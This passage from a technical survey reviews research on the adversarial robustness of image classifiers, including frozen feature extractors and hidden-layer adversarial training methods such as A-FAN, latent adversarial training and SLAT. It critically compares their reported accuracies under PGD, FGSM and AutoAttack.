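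Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao (2023), in *A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors*, prove a more general version in which the attacker may alter either image. Two images from different classes conflict if the attacker can give them the same features. Under attack, the correct-class probabilities that any head can guarantee for two conflicting images add up to at most 1. From the full set of conflicts, they calculate a minimum for the loss of any head. In small networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing, this minimum was generally lower for adversarially trained extractors than for ordinary ones, and narrower layers raised it.

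Real attacks bring features close together without making them coincide, which weakens the argument. The margin formula partly covers this case. If the attacked frog's features lie within a distance r of the truck's, and r is smaller than the truck's feature margin, a linear head labels both images "truck". The attack on CaffeNet by Sabour and colleagues left about 12% of the original feature distance on average. In the ten-class example, 12% of the distance between two means is 0.18, well below the margin of 0.745.

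A more flexible head could in principle fit a boundary into the remaining gap, but its scores would have to change steeply over a short distance, and a white-box attacker could target that boundary directly. A robust head is therefore unlikely when the overlap is approximate, though only exact overlap rules it out.

One defense is to let the classifier abstain. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that if a classifier must assign a class to every point in feature space, then for at least one class, moving the features of almost any example far enough in a random direction changes the label with probability nearly one half. The theorem assumes that an attacker can move features any distance, which a pixel budget may not allow.

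### Testing the argument on real backbones

If robustness lies mainly in the extractor, replacing the head of a robust network should do little harm. Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested this on wide ResNets adversarially trained in pixel space on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They divided each network into 17 blocks, reset the last few to random weights, and retrained only those on clean images. They then attacked the whole network with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

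When Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the final layers, the networks kept their original robustness and gained slightly. As they retrained more blocks, robust accuracy fell suddenly. The new layers were trained without attacked images, so any remaining robustness came from the frozen layers.

They also moved frozen extractors to new tasks, training a single new layer on clean images, which preserved some robustness but lost much of it. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary CIFAR-100 extractor gave 83.05% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy, while an adversarially trained one gave 72.05% and 17.70%. A robust ImageNet extractor gave 22.66% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the smaller budget of 5/255, compared with 53.11% for a network of the same design trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

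Deeper heads raised accuracy under PGD even on an ordinary extractor, but the gain disappeared when the attack used a different loss. With an ImageNet extractor and CIFAR-100 as the new task, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% with a linear head to 6.61% with five hidden layers. Shafahi and colleagues suspected that the deeper heads had only made the gradients too small for PGD to follow. When they switched to the Carlini–Wagner loss, which compares scores directly and does not flatten out when the network is very confident, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

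None of these heads trained on attacked images, so perhaps a better-trained head would have done more with an ordinary extractor. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, provide the missing test, which they call adversarial linear probing. It runs seven steps of PGD on the pixels, through the backbone and head together, but updates only the linear head. They used two kinds of transformer, ViT and Swin, pretrained on ImageNet with or without adversarial training, along with a ViT from CLIP, which learned from a much larger set of captioned images. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10 under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, in a white-box test:

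| Backbone | Only the head trained, clean images | Only the head trained, attacked images | All weights trained, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ViT, ImageNet | – | 0.21% | 50.45% |
| Ordinary ViT, CLIP | – | 0.00% | 45.26% |
| Ordinary Swin, ImageNet | – | 1.62% | 51.79% |
| Robust ViT, ImageNet | 19.87% | 35.81% | 51.62% |
| Robust Swin, ImageNet | 21.91% | 37.30% | 59.12% |

On the ordinary backbones, training the head on attacked images added almost no robustness, and clean accuracy fell to between 42% and 75%. This is expected if attacked images of one class have nearly the same features as clean images of another, because the head must then mislabel one group to label the other correctly. Training all the weights on the same attacked images gave 45% to 52% accuracy under attack, so the obstacle was the frozen features, not the data or the architecture.

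The head does matter once the extractor keeps the classes at least partly apart. With the robust backbones, training the head on attacked images instead of clean ones raised robust accuracy under PGD by about 16 percentage points for ViT and 15 for Swin. However, PGD overstates how robust these models are. Under AutoAttack, the robust Swin with an adversarially trained head had 26.6% robust accuracy, compared with 54.9% after Hua and colleagues trained all its weights on attacked images.

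These experiments leave open the case of a deep head trained on attacked images over an ordinary backbone. The frozen-extractor argument gives little reason to expect this to work, but it is not conclusive because the overlap is only approximate.

Freezing the backbone isn't always best, even when the backbone is robust. With their robust CIFAR-100 backbone, Nern and colleagues obtained 42.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by training only a new head, but 3.9% after fine-tuning the whole network. Full fine-tuning worked better with the robust ImageNet backbone, which had large feature shifts on CIFAR-10 images, raising robust accuracy to 38.4% from about 16% with a new head alone.

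### Which pixel directions matter

The Lipschitz constant treats all feature directions alike, although an attacker can move the features much further in some than in others. For a small pixel change δ,

h(x + δ) ≈ h(x) + Jδ

where J, the Jacobian, is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each pixel value. J plays the part of the encoder W in Stevinson and colleagues' toy networks, so for a fixed ℓ2 length, the pixel change that most lowers the score difference between classes y and j is

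δ ∝ Jᵀ(w_j − w_y)

The pixel distance to the boundary is approximately

m_j(h(x)) / ‖Jᵀ(w_y − w_j)‖

Near x, the largest singular value of J can serve as the constant L in the Lipschitz bound. Chen and colleagues use a similar quantity, "maximum local sensitivity", to measure how strongly a network responds to small input changes. With this value, the bound gives the correct margin only if w_y − w_j points in the direction in which pixel changes can move the features most. Otherwise the true margin is larger, which helps to explain why Nern and colleagues' condition missed so many robust images. The formula also shows when feature-space training wastes effort. If Jᵀ shrinks an adversarial direction almost to zero, small pixel changes can barely move the features in that direction, so training against it protects the head from a shift that hardly ever happens.

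Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, tested how few pixel directions account for an attack. Their method starts from a ReLU layer. At a given input z, the layer has the same effect as multiplying z by I − vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector along z − |z|. The name comes from Householder reflections, which have the similar form I − 2vvᵀ. Passing the change made by layer ℓ back through the transposed weights gives one pixel direction per layer:

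ψ_ℓ = W₁ᵀ W₂ᵀ ⋯ W_ℓᵀ (σ(z_ℓ) − z_ℓ)

Here σ is the ReLU function. The calculation resembles multiplication by Jᵀ, but it uses neither derivatives nor the activations of the earlier layers.

For a small convolutional network trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, this gave seven directions out of 784. Johnson and Rim attacked the network with AutoAttack, allowing perturbations up to a tenth of the image's length, and the attack succeeded on 28.01% of test images. When they removed the seven directions from the finished perturbations, the success rate fell to 9.20%. Removing seven random directions reduced it only to 25.42%.

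The perturbations depend heavily on this small subspace. But the control removes very little, because a random seven-dimensional subspace contains on average less than 1% of a perturbation's squared length. Johnson and Rim also did not run a new attack restricted to the remaining 777 directions, which might have found other ways to fool the network. Moving images along the seven directions, by up to three times the budget, succeeded in only 7.79% of cases, compared with 1.88% for random directions. The seven directions depend on the image and the weights but not on the label, so they show where the network is sensitive but not where the nearest boundary is.

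Johnson and Rim then trained all the weights of such a network with a penalty based on the same expansion. The penalty adds each layer's effect on the class scores to the network's output and discourages any resulting change in the prediction. It takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. Under AutoAttack, the network matched 40-step pixel-space adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's length. But at 1.2% the undefended network already had 99.10% accuracy, which left little room for improvement. At 10%, accuracy was 71.47% without a defence, 88.47% with the penalty and 93.69% with 40-step adversarial training.

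## Perturbed features as training data for better accuracy

Researchers first trained classifiers on perturbed features to improve their accuracy on ordinary images, and treated resistance to attack as a side benefit. A network trained on slightly perturbed features is less able to rely on accidental details of its training images. The training therefore acts as a regulariser, a technique that limits overfitting. The perturbations can be weak and need not resemble anything an attacker could produce, because the only goal is accuracy on ordinary images.

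Early results from perturbing hidden layers were mixed. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who introduced FGSM in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, noted that earlier work had found hidden layers the best place to perturb. In their experiments, when hidden activations (the numbers a layer outputs) had no upper limit, training made the activations very large, so the perturbation became small by comparison. This is the rescaling problem that makes a fixed feature budget hard to interpret. Perturbing the final hidden layer also caused underfitting, which they attributed to the linear head being too inflexible to resist the perturbation. Their best results with hidden layers left that layer unperturbed, and for most networks they preferred to perturb the pixels.

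### Reusing gradients from the previous batch

Sankaranarayanan, Jain and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, found a way to perturb every hidden layer at almost no extra cost. A network trains on images in batches, and after each batch it computes the gradient of the loss at every layer in order to update the weights. The method keeps these gradients and uses them on the next batch:

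1. Train on the first batch as usual. At each convolutional block, store the sign of the loss gradient with respect to the block's activations.
2. Pass the next batch through the network, adding the stored signs, multiplied by ε, to the activations at each block.
3. Compute the loss on the result, using the images' correct labels, and update all the weights.
4. Replace the stored signs with those from the new gradients, and repeat.

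In symbols, the activations aₗ at block ℓ for batch t become

aₗ(t) + ε · sign(∇ₗ L(t − 1))

where L(t − 1) is the loss on the previous batch and ∇ₗ is its gradient at block ℓ. An ordinary FGSM attack on the features would use the gradient for the current image, which takes an extra forward and backward pass. Here each image gets a perturbation computed for a different image.

The method perturbs features after batch normalisation, which standardises each channel across the batch. The size of the perturbation also depends on the range of the gradients at each layer. The network runs without perturbations at test time, and the method does not use pixel-space adversarial training.

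### Why another image's gradient does damage

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues argue that a gradient computed for one image harms the classification of another because the two images usually belong to different classes, so the perturbation tends to move the features towards an adversarial class. They illustrate this with a two-dimensional plot of a VGG network's penultimate features for two CIFAR-10 classes. As the perturbation strength ε rose to 0.06, the two clusters merged and accuracy fell from 91.9% to 34.6%. With random noise of the same strength, the clusters stayed separate and accuracy was 85.8%.

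The gradient formula for a linear head shows that the features move towards a wrong class that the previous image could be mistaken for, not towards the previous image's true class. Suppose the previous image was a cat that the network tends to confuse with a dog. The gradient that raises its loss points away from the cat weight vector and towards the dog one, so adding it to the features of a truck pushes them towards "dog".

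We can estimate the distances using the ten-class simplex if we ignore the step that keeps only the gradient's sign. At the truck mean, the truck score is 1 and the dog score is −0.111. Moving in the direction of w_dog − w_cat raises the dog score and leaves the truck score unchanged, so the dog score overtakes it after a distance of 1.491. This borrowed cat-to-dog direction takes exactly twice as long a step as the direct route from truck to dog, which crosses the boundary at 0.745. A random direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions barely changes any class score, which would explain why noise had so little effect.

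However, a small step along a gradient borrowed from another class may barely raise an image's loss, or not raise it at all. *Adversarial Noise Layer* (You, Ye and colleagues, 2018) made this objection after comparing gradients in a small network trained on handwritten digits. Gradients from two images of the digit 0 had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from a 0 and another digit averaged between −0.13 and 0.09.

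You et al. proposed two alternatives. One computes the gradient on the current image, which nearly doubles the training time of a VGG-16, from 14.26 to 27.57 seconds per epoch. The other stores a gradient for each class and reuses it on later images of the same class, which takes 15.83 seconds per epoch. For a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, they report test errors of 8.45% with ordinary training, 5.90% with Sankaranarayanan et al.'s method, 5.46% with the stored class gradients and 5.35% with the current gradient.

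This comparison has weaknesses. The 5.90% matches the result Sankaranarayanan and colleagues had published, so You and colleagues probably did not rerun the method. They also changed how the perturbations were scaled and varied their size at random. Still, the results do not support the idea that gradients from other classes make better training perturbations than those from the same class.

The direction of the perturbation matters. Gaussian noise left the error at 8.54%. Reversing the sign of the perturbation, which made the training features easier to classify, raised the error to 75.80%.

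### Accuracy on clean images

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report higher clean accuracy for every network they tried. On CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs, a ResNet-56 rose from 91.53% to 94.1%, while a ResNet-20 and a VGG each gained less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the three networks gained between 2.5 and 3.2 points. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, rose from 56.1% to 59.2%. The method also outperformed dropout, a standard regulariser that sets random activations to zero. A VGG on CIFAR-100 reached 70.5% with dropout alone, 72.3% with perturbations alone and 73.1% with both.

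Part of the largest gain probably comes from a weak baseline. In *Adversarial Feature Augmentation and Normalization for Visual Recognition* (2021), Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained a ResNet-56 without perturbations on only 90% of the CIFAR-10 training images and reached 93.59% accuracy. Their ResNet-20, also trained without perturbations, reached 91.25%, slightly more than the 91.1% that Sankaranarayanan and colleagues obtained with perturbations. The gain for wide ResNets is more convincing because the baseline was already strong. Combining the method with an ordinary loss on clean features reduced their CIFAR-100 error from a published 19.25% to 17.1%.

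Perturbing deeper layers helped most. In a VGG trained on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues started with the first convolutional layer and extended the perturbations further into the network, one pooling layer at a time:

| Layers perturbed | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Up to the first pooling layer | 89.5% |
| Up to the second | 89.62% |
| Up to the third | 90.24% |
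| Up to the fourth | 91.1% |
| Up to the fifth | 91.3% |

Because each row includes all the layers in the rows above it, the experiment doesn't show how well the deep layers would do alone. In a related test on an undefended network, adding borrowed gradients only to the pixels barely reduced accuracy. The technique seems to depend on hidden layers, where images share more of the directions that matter for classification.

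### The FGSM test

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also tested whether the training made networks harder to fool through their pixels. They compared ordinary training with four alternatives on CIFAR-10 and attacked the test images with FGSM:

| Training | Clean | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.06 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 67.5% | 41.2% | 34.7% |
| Borrowed gradients on hidden layers | 91.2% | 87.95% | 79.11% | 68.37% |
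| Borrowed gradients, plus clean loss | 91.5% | 86.07% | 75.72% | 64.76% |
| FGSM on hidden layers, plus clean loss | 90.9% | 87.79% | 79.65% | 69.92% |
| FGSM on pixels, plus clean loss | 88.7% | 86.4% | 81.4% | 77.1% |

At the strongest setting, training with borrowed gradients was nearly twice as accurate as ordinary training. It came within two points of applying FGSM to the hidden layers, which needs extra computation. Training on perturbed pixels did best against large perturbations, but it was the only method that reduced clean accuracy.

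A small experiment suggests a reason for this trade-off. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers on greyscale CIFAR-10 images and computed the singular values of the Jacobian, which measure how strongly the features respond to pixel changes in different directions. FGSM training on pixels reduced the response in all directions. Training with borrowed gradients mainly reduced it where it was already weak, so the network stayed sensitive to the strongest directions. That sensitivity helps the network tell classes apart, but an attacker can also exploit it.

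The robust accuracies in the table are much less informative than they look, because FGSM takes only one step. If the loss is nonlinear within the perturbation budget, FGSM can miss perturbations in that budget that raise the loss much more.

Even the undefended network kept 34.7% accuracy at the largest budget, whereas an ordinary ResNet-18 trained by Chen and colleagues had 0.00% under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The 77.1% for pixel training is also implausibly high as a measure of true robustness, since the best networks today reach only about 75% at 8/255. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues do not state the scale of ε. The largest budget would be about three times 8/255 if they measured it on pixel values from 0 to 1, or roughly 6/255 if they measured it after standardising the pixels.

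The paper also does not specify whether the researchers computed a new attack for each network or used one set of attacked images on all of them. The second would be an easier test because the attack would not be tailored to each network.

A network can also score well under FGSM after the collapse that one-step training on pixels sometimes causes. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes collapsed networks whose accuracy under FGSM is higher than their clean accuracy. In one network, FGSM accuracy fell sharply at a budget of 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255. The network had learned to handle perturbations of particular sizes rather than all sizes within the budget.

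PGD scores can also hide failures. Pan and Yao (2026) report in *FastAT Benchmark* that a ResNet-18 trained with one fast method averaged 50.74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ten-step PGD but 32.46% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results had a standard deviation of 25 points across three runs, which suggests that at least one run had failed.

Borrowed gradients may not have the same problem, because the method perturbs hidden layers rather than training against FGSM on pixels. But the FGSM test could not have detected the problem if they did. You et al. also tested their variants only with FGSM. They perturbed the input as well as the hidden layers, so their results do not isolate the effect of perturbing features.

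### A-FAN

Chen and colleagues' method, A-FAN, attacks the features of the current image with PGD. For classification, it perturbs the features in the last block of a ResNet and trains the whole network, without pixel-space adversarial training. For each image, it samples three perturbation strengths between zero and a small maximum, so that the network trains on both weak and somewhat stronger perturbations.

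The network does not train directly on these perturbed features. A-FAN measures their mean μ_adv and standard deviation σ_adv, using the batch normalisation statistics, and gives the clean features the same mean and spread:

f_mix = σ_adv · (f_clean − μ_clean) / σ_clean + μ_adv

The training loss adds the losses on the three resulting sets of features to the ordinary loss on the clean features. Because the statistics describe a whole batch, this step probably removes much of what was specific to each image's adversarial direction. Even so, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 reached 94.82% clean accuracy with the full method, compared with 94.45% when it trained on the perturbed features themselves and 93.59% with ordinary training.

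The gains on ImageNet were similar. Accuracy rose from 75.21% to 76.33% for a ResNet-50 and from 78.31% to 78.69% for a ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues also compared A-FAN with AdvProp, which improves clean accuracy by training on perturbed pixels. An EfficientNet-B0, a small ImageNet network, reached 77.50% with A-FAN and 77.60% with AdvProp, but each epoch took less than half as long with A-FAN.

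Chen and colleagues got their best results by perturbing only the last block, and adding other blocks reduced accuracy. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, by contrast, perturbed many layers at once. Goodfellow and colleagues saw underfitting when they perturbed the final hidden layer, which A-FAN perhaps avoided because its perturbations are so weak. The CIFAR experiments used five steps of 0.5/255, which can change each feature by at most about 0.01.

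Stronger perturbations reduced clean accuracy. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 had 69.38% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 70.25% with one attack step, but 68.65% with three steps and 67.42% with five. This is a problem for using the same training to defend against pixel attacks, which can move features into another class's cluster.

Chen and colleagues did test a pixel attack, although robustness was not their aim. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255:

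| Training | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% |
| A-FAN | 4.86% |
| Pixel-space adversarial training | 50.72% |

A-FAN's robustness has been described as "moderate", but its 4.86% accuracy under attack is below the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, and AutoAttack would probably lower it further. The result shows that perturbing features can improve clean accuracy while giving almost no protection. We can't infer from it how borrowed gradients would do under PGD, because the two methods use different perturbations on different numbers of layers.

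### Learned perturbations for each class

*Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (Li, 2026) departs further from adversarial training. Its method, Learning to Perturb Activations (LPA), learns one perturbation for each class and adds it to the activations of every image in that class at a chosen hidden layer. LPA finds each perturbation with three steps of PGD within an ℓ2 budget that varies by class and layer.

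On datasets with equally many images per class, LPA raises the loss only for classes with below-average accuracy. For the other classes, it looks for the perturbation that lowers the loss most. Li expects raising the loss to give weak classes more varied training data, and lowering it to reduce strong classes' influence on the decision boundaries. When You et al. used perturbations that lowered the loss, their networks did very badly, but they applied these perturbations to all classes and at many layers.

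LPA reduced a ResNet-110's error on CIFAR-100 from 24.56% to 21.92%, compared with 22.65% for the best competing method, which perturbs the class scores directly. On CIFAR-10, LPA reduced the error from 5.91% to 4.82%. It also improved accuracy when the test images came from a different source from the training images. On PACS, a benchmark that includes photographs, paintings and sketches, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 87.8% when the perturbations raised the loss for every class.

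Perturbing the output of the ResNet-110's third stage worked best, and added about 18% to the training time. Li argues that perturbing the penultimate features can change the class scores in more ways than perturbing the scores themselves. Setting aside differences in budget, this cannot be true for a linear head, because perturbing the scores directly can already produce every combination of score changes. Any advantage must come from how the budget limits the perturbation, or from perturbing earlier layers, where the rest of the network can respond differently to each image.

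Li did not test pixel attacks. LPA lowers the loss for some classes, which means it trains the network on features that are easier to classify than the clean ones. There is little reason to expect those classes to become harder to attack.

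## Adding hidden-layer attacks to robust training

A-FAN, which perturbed features but not pixels, gave almost no protection against pixel attacks. Other researchers kept pixel-space adversarial training and added attacks on hidden layers. Pixel-space training already makes their networks resist pixel attacks, so these experiments measure what the hidden-layer attacks add.

### Weak hidden layers in robust networks

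In *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019) started with networks already adversarially trained with PGD on pixels. They split each network at a series of layers, with a lower part hᵢ and an upper part gᵢ for each layer i. They then ran PGD on the features and measured how often gᵢ still chose the correct class.

On every dataset, the upper parts of the network were less accurate under these attacks than the complete network was under pixel attacks. Accuracy generally fell as the cut moved deeper, then partly recovered in the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues concluded that adversarial training on pixels leaves the hidden layers highly vulnerable.

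How much this means depends on the hidden budget, which they derived from the pixel attack itself:

εᵢ ∝ mean over x of ‖hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(x′)‖∞

Here x′ is the image x after a pixel attack. The formula averages, over the images, the furthest distance that the attack moves any single feature. The budget is proportional to this average in the published paper and equal to it in an earlier version, listed under Sinha, Singh and colleagues.

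Setting the budget this way avoids the rescaling problem, because the budget scales with the features. The budget also shrinks if the lower part of the network becomes more stable. It serves a similar purpose to the Lipschitz bound, but is measured from how far real attacks move the features rather than derived from the worst possible case.

However, the budget also lets the hidden attack shift the features further than the pixel attack does. Suppose a layer has three features and a pixel attack moves them by 0.1, −0.4 and 0.05. The largest change is 0.4, so the hidden attack may move each feature by up to 0.4 in either direction. The pixel attack's shift has a length of 0.42, while the hidden attack's can reach 0.69. With d features, the hidden shift can be up to √d times as long as the largest single change, and a convolutional layer has thousands of features.

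The low accuracy of the upper parts therefore largely results from how the test is set up. The hidden attack's budget equals the average shift that pixel attacks cause in the features. When a pixel attack shifts an image's features by no more than this average, the hidden attack can make the same shift, as well as many others that may not correspond to any image. So low accuracy under the hidden attack is not evidence that an attacker could exploit the weakness by changing pixels.

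Kumari and colleagues also estimated how sharply each part of the network responds to small changes. The complete network was less sensitive after adversarial training than after ordinary training, but the upper parts showed no such pattern. This only weakly supports their diagnosis, because their estimates used random noise, which disturbs features far less than an attack of the same size.

### Fine-tuning on both attacks

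Their remedy, which they named latent adversarial training, is a short period of extra training for a network that is already robust. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Run PGD on the pixels of a batch of images and compute the loss on the attacked images.
2. Compute the features of the unaltered images at a chosen layer m, and set the hidden budget from the shift that pixel attacks cause there.
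3. Run PGD on those features, within the hidden budget, and compute the loss on the result.
4. Add the two losses, with weights ω and 1 − ω, and update the network's weights.

The combined loss for an image x with label y is

ω · L( f(x + δ), y ) + (1 − ω) · L( gₘ(hₘ(x) + δₘ), y )

where δ is the pixel perturbation and δₘ the hidden one. The best value of ω was 0.2, so the hidden attack received four times the weight of the pixel attack. The two perturbations never act together, since the hidden attack starts from the features of a clean image.

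Kumari and colleagues compared this with two other ways of continuing the training for the same number of epochs. One used pixel attacks alone. The other followed the steps above but replaced the hidden attack with Gaussian noise on the features. The pixel budget was 8/255, except on the MNIST digits, where it was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. SVHN consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones. The robust accuracies are for 100 steps of PGD:

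| Dataset | Robust, pixel attacks only | Robust, with feature noise | Robust, with hidden attacks | Clean, pixel attacks only | Clean, with hidden attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.19% | 46.41% | 53.04% | 87.27% | 87.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.21% | 21.86% | 26.41% | 60.38% | 60.94% |
| SVHN | 53.52% | 53.96% | 59.97% | 91.88% | 91.65% |
| Restricted ImageNet | 16.04% | 17.32% | 20.11% | 91.83% | 89.86% |
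| MNIST | 92.92% | 92.16% | 93.31% | 98.40% | 98.38% |

The gains are large given that training took only two epochs on CIFAR-10, five on CIFAR-100 and one on SVHN. Clean accuracy rose slightly on the two CIFAR datasets but fell by two points on Restricted ImageNet.

The noise control uses the same two-part loss and perturbs the same layer, yet it hardly changed robust accuracy on most datasets. The gain must therefore come mainly from the direction of the hidden perturbation, rather than from the extra loss term or from disturbing features during training.

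The strength of the hidden-layer attack also mattered. In Kumari and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, training with a single FGSM step on the features gave only 48.83% robust accuracy. PGD within an ℓ2 budget gave 53.46%, about the same as PGD within an ℓ∞ budget. The paper prints the 53.46% and the clean accuracy of 88.02% in reverse order.

Robust accuracy rose as the attacked layer moved deeper into the network, then fell for the last layers. This matches the diagnosis, where the upper parts became weaker with depth until the last few layers. The best layer to attack on CIFAR-10 was layer 11 in the paper's numbering, which skips some layers.

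Kumari and colleagues report results for the best layer on each dataset, which somewhat favours their method in the comparison. This probably matters little on CIFAR-10, where the network still had 53.50% robust accuracy when they picked one of four layers at random at each training step.

Training against feature vectors that a pixel attacker mostly cannot produce may help because the budget adapts. A pixel attack's effect on the scores depends on how far the lower part of the network moves the features and how strongly the upper part reacts. Training the upper part to withstand any shift of the measured size limits its reaction, and if the lower part moved the features further, the budget would grow in the next step. This would also explain why the last layers are less useful, since little of the network lies above them to be trained this way. Kumari and colleagues did not test this explanation.

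### What AutoAttack leaves of the gain

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* includes a test of the CIFAR-10 WideResNet-34-10 that Kumari and colleagues released. The network's robust accuracy was 49.12%, below the reported 53.04%.

There is no AutoAttack figure there for the control network that continued training on pixel attacks alone. The nearest substitute is the network from the 2018 paper that established PGD training, which has the same architecture and scored 44.04%. It closely matches the network that Kumari and colleagues started from. Clean accuracy is 87.14% for the 2018 network and 87.25% for their starting network, and the robust accuracy reported before AutoAttack was 47.04% for both.

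The gain on this comparison is 5.1 percentage points, about three quarters of the 6.9 in the original table. AutoAttack lowered the 2018 network's reported accuracy by 3.0 points and the fine-tuned network's by 3.9, a modest difference. Thirteen of the 49 deterministic defences in the same evaluation lost more than ten points.

The results of the individual attacks also show no sign that the fine-tuning merely hid the gradients. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, left the network with 58.20% accuracy, while the gradient-based attacks reduced it to between 49% and 52%. If hidden gradients had been protecting the network, Square Attack would probably have lowered accuracy more than the others. Kumari and colleagues' own tests are also evidence against hidden gradients, since their network resisted both query-only attacks and attacks transferred from another robust network better than the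 control did.

The improvement is therefore real, but it started from a low base. RobustBench lists 49.25% for a smaller network, a ResNet-50 from a public software library, and 53.42% for a wider one, WideResNet-34-20, both adversarially trained on pixels alone. The experiment shows that hidden attacks improved one particular robust network, but not whether they would add as much to a network whose pixel training was better tuned.

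### Using hidden layers to attack

If pixel attackers could exploit the weakness of the hidden layers, an attack aimed at those layers should beat ordinary PGD. Kumari and colleagues built one, called Latent Attack, which alternates between two searches. The first looks for a change to a hidden layer's features that would alter the prediction. The second looks for a pixel change within the budget that brings the image's features close to those altered features. This second search resembles Sabour and colleagues' attack, except that its target is a computed feature vector rather than the features of a real image.

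Latent Attack and PGD gave similar results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the paper's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 47.46% under Latent Attack and 47.41% under ten-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 it was 22.87% and 23.01%. The only clear difference was on MNIST, where accuracy was 90.78% under Latent Attack and 92.52% under 100 steps of PGD. The Latent Attack figures are for the most effective layer in each network, which was always the first or second in the paper's numbering.

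This counts against the more alarming reading of the diagnosis. PGD on the features found many ways to fool the upper layers, but hardly any of them helped a pixel attacker on CIFAR. The attack may have optimised poorly, though, and a better one might have got closer to its targets.

*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) attaches a small linear classifier to each block of the network and trains it to recognise the classes from that block's features, leaving the network itself unchanged. The white-box attack then alters the pixels to raise a weighted mixture of the loss from one of these classifiers and the loss from the network's own output. It succeeds if the original network misclassifies the image.

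In most of the defended networks, the second-to-last block was the weakest. LAFEAT lowered accuracy further than AutoAttack on all 20 CIFAR-10 defences that Yu and colleagues compared, and it used at most 6,000 forward passes per image, compared with AutoAttack's 8,300.

On the twelve most robust networks, LAFEAT lowered robust accuracy by only 0.06 to 0.16 percentage points more than AutoAttack did. The difference was larger for defences that had already done badly against AutoAttack. One defence, originally reported to have 78.68% robust accuracy, had 13.42% under AutoAttack and 11.16% under LAFEAT. Another, reported at 68.7%, had 36.45% under AutoAttack and 35.24% under LAFEAT.

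Yu and colleagues did not test the network that Kumari and colleagues fine-tuned. The results for other networks with conventional adversarial training suggest that LAFEAT would reduce its 49.12% robust accuracy only slightly. Still, a defence that trains on hidden perturbations should be tested against attacks through the hidden layers, particularly attacks that can target a layer left out of the training.

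They also ran a small training experiment. Both of its networks, of a type called WideResNet-32-10, had seven-step PGD training on pixels. In one of them, the classifiers attached to the hidden blocks also had to label the attacked images correctly:

| Test | Output trained on attacked images | Output and hidden classifiers trained on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 79.56% | 83.53% |
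| 100-step PGD | 47.06% | 47.17% |
| LAFEAT without hidden layers | 41.21% | 41.50% |
| LAFEAT with hidden layers | 41.05% | 41.26% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more robust hidden features make the whole network more robust. The evidence is weak, because the gains in robust accuracy are only 0.1 to 0.3 points and come from a single pair of networks. The four-point rise in clean accuracy, with no loss of robustness, is more interesting.

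The contrast with Kumari and colleagues' seven-point gain may come from the methods. Yu and colleagues perturbed only the pixels and imposed extra requirements on the resulting hidden features, whereas Kumari and colleagues perturbed the features directly, which exposes the upper layers to a much wider range of shifts.

### Hidden perturbations in a single step

Kumari and colleagues used hidden-layer attacks to improve a network that had already been through compute-intensive training. Park and Lee (2021), in *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation*, used them from the start to make a faster kind of training work. Plain FGSM training is fast but can collapse, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Their method, single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT), perturbs some hidden layers along with the pixels to prevent this.

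The hidden perturbations cost almost nothing. To find the gradient at the pixels, the backward pass has to compute the gradient at every layer in between, and FGSM training throws these intermediate results away. SLAT keeps the ones it needs:

1. Pass the clean image forward and then backward, and store the loss gradient at the pixels and at the chosen hidden layers.
2. Pass the image forward again. At each chosen layer k, including the pixels, add the perturbation δₖ = ηₖ · sign(∇ₖL).
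3. Compute the loss on the final output and update all the weights.

Here ∇ₖL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the features at layer k, and ηₖ is the step size. Park and Lee set ηₖ to 8/255 at every layer. SLAT computes an image's perturbations from that image's own gradients, whereas Sankaranarayanan and colleagues use gradients from other images.

#### The implicit penalty

Park and Lee explain the benefit with a short calculation. For small perturbations, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the perturbation, and the contributions from different layers add up. At layer k the contribution is

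∇ₖL · ηₖ sign(∇ₖL) = ηₖ ‖∇ₖL‖₁

because multiplying each number by its own sign gives its absolute value. With a gradient of (0.3, −0.1), for instance, the signs are (1, −1) and the product is 0.4. The training loss is therefore approximately

L(clean image) + Σₖ ηₖ ‖∇ₖL‖₁

so minimising it also penalises large gradients at each perturbed layer.

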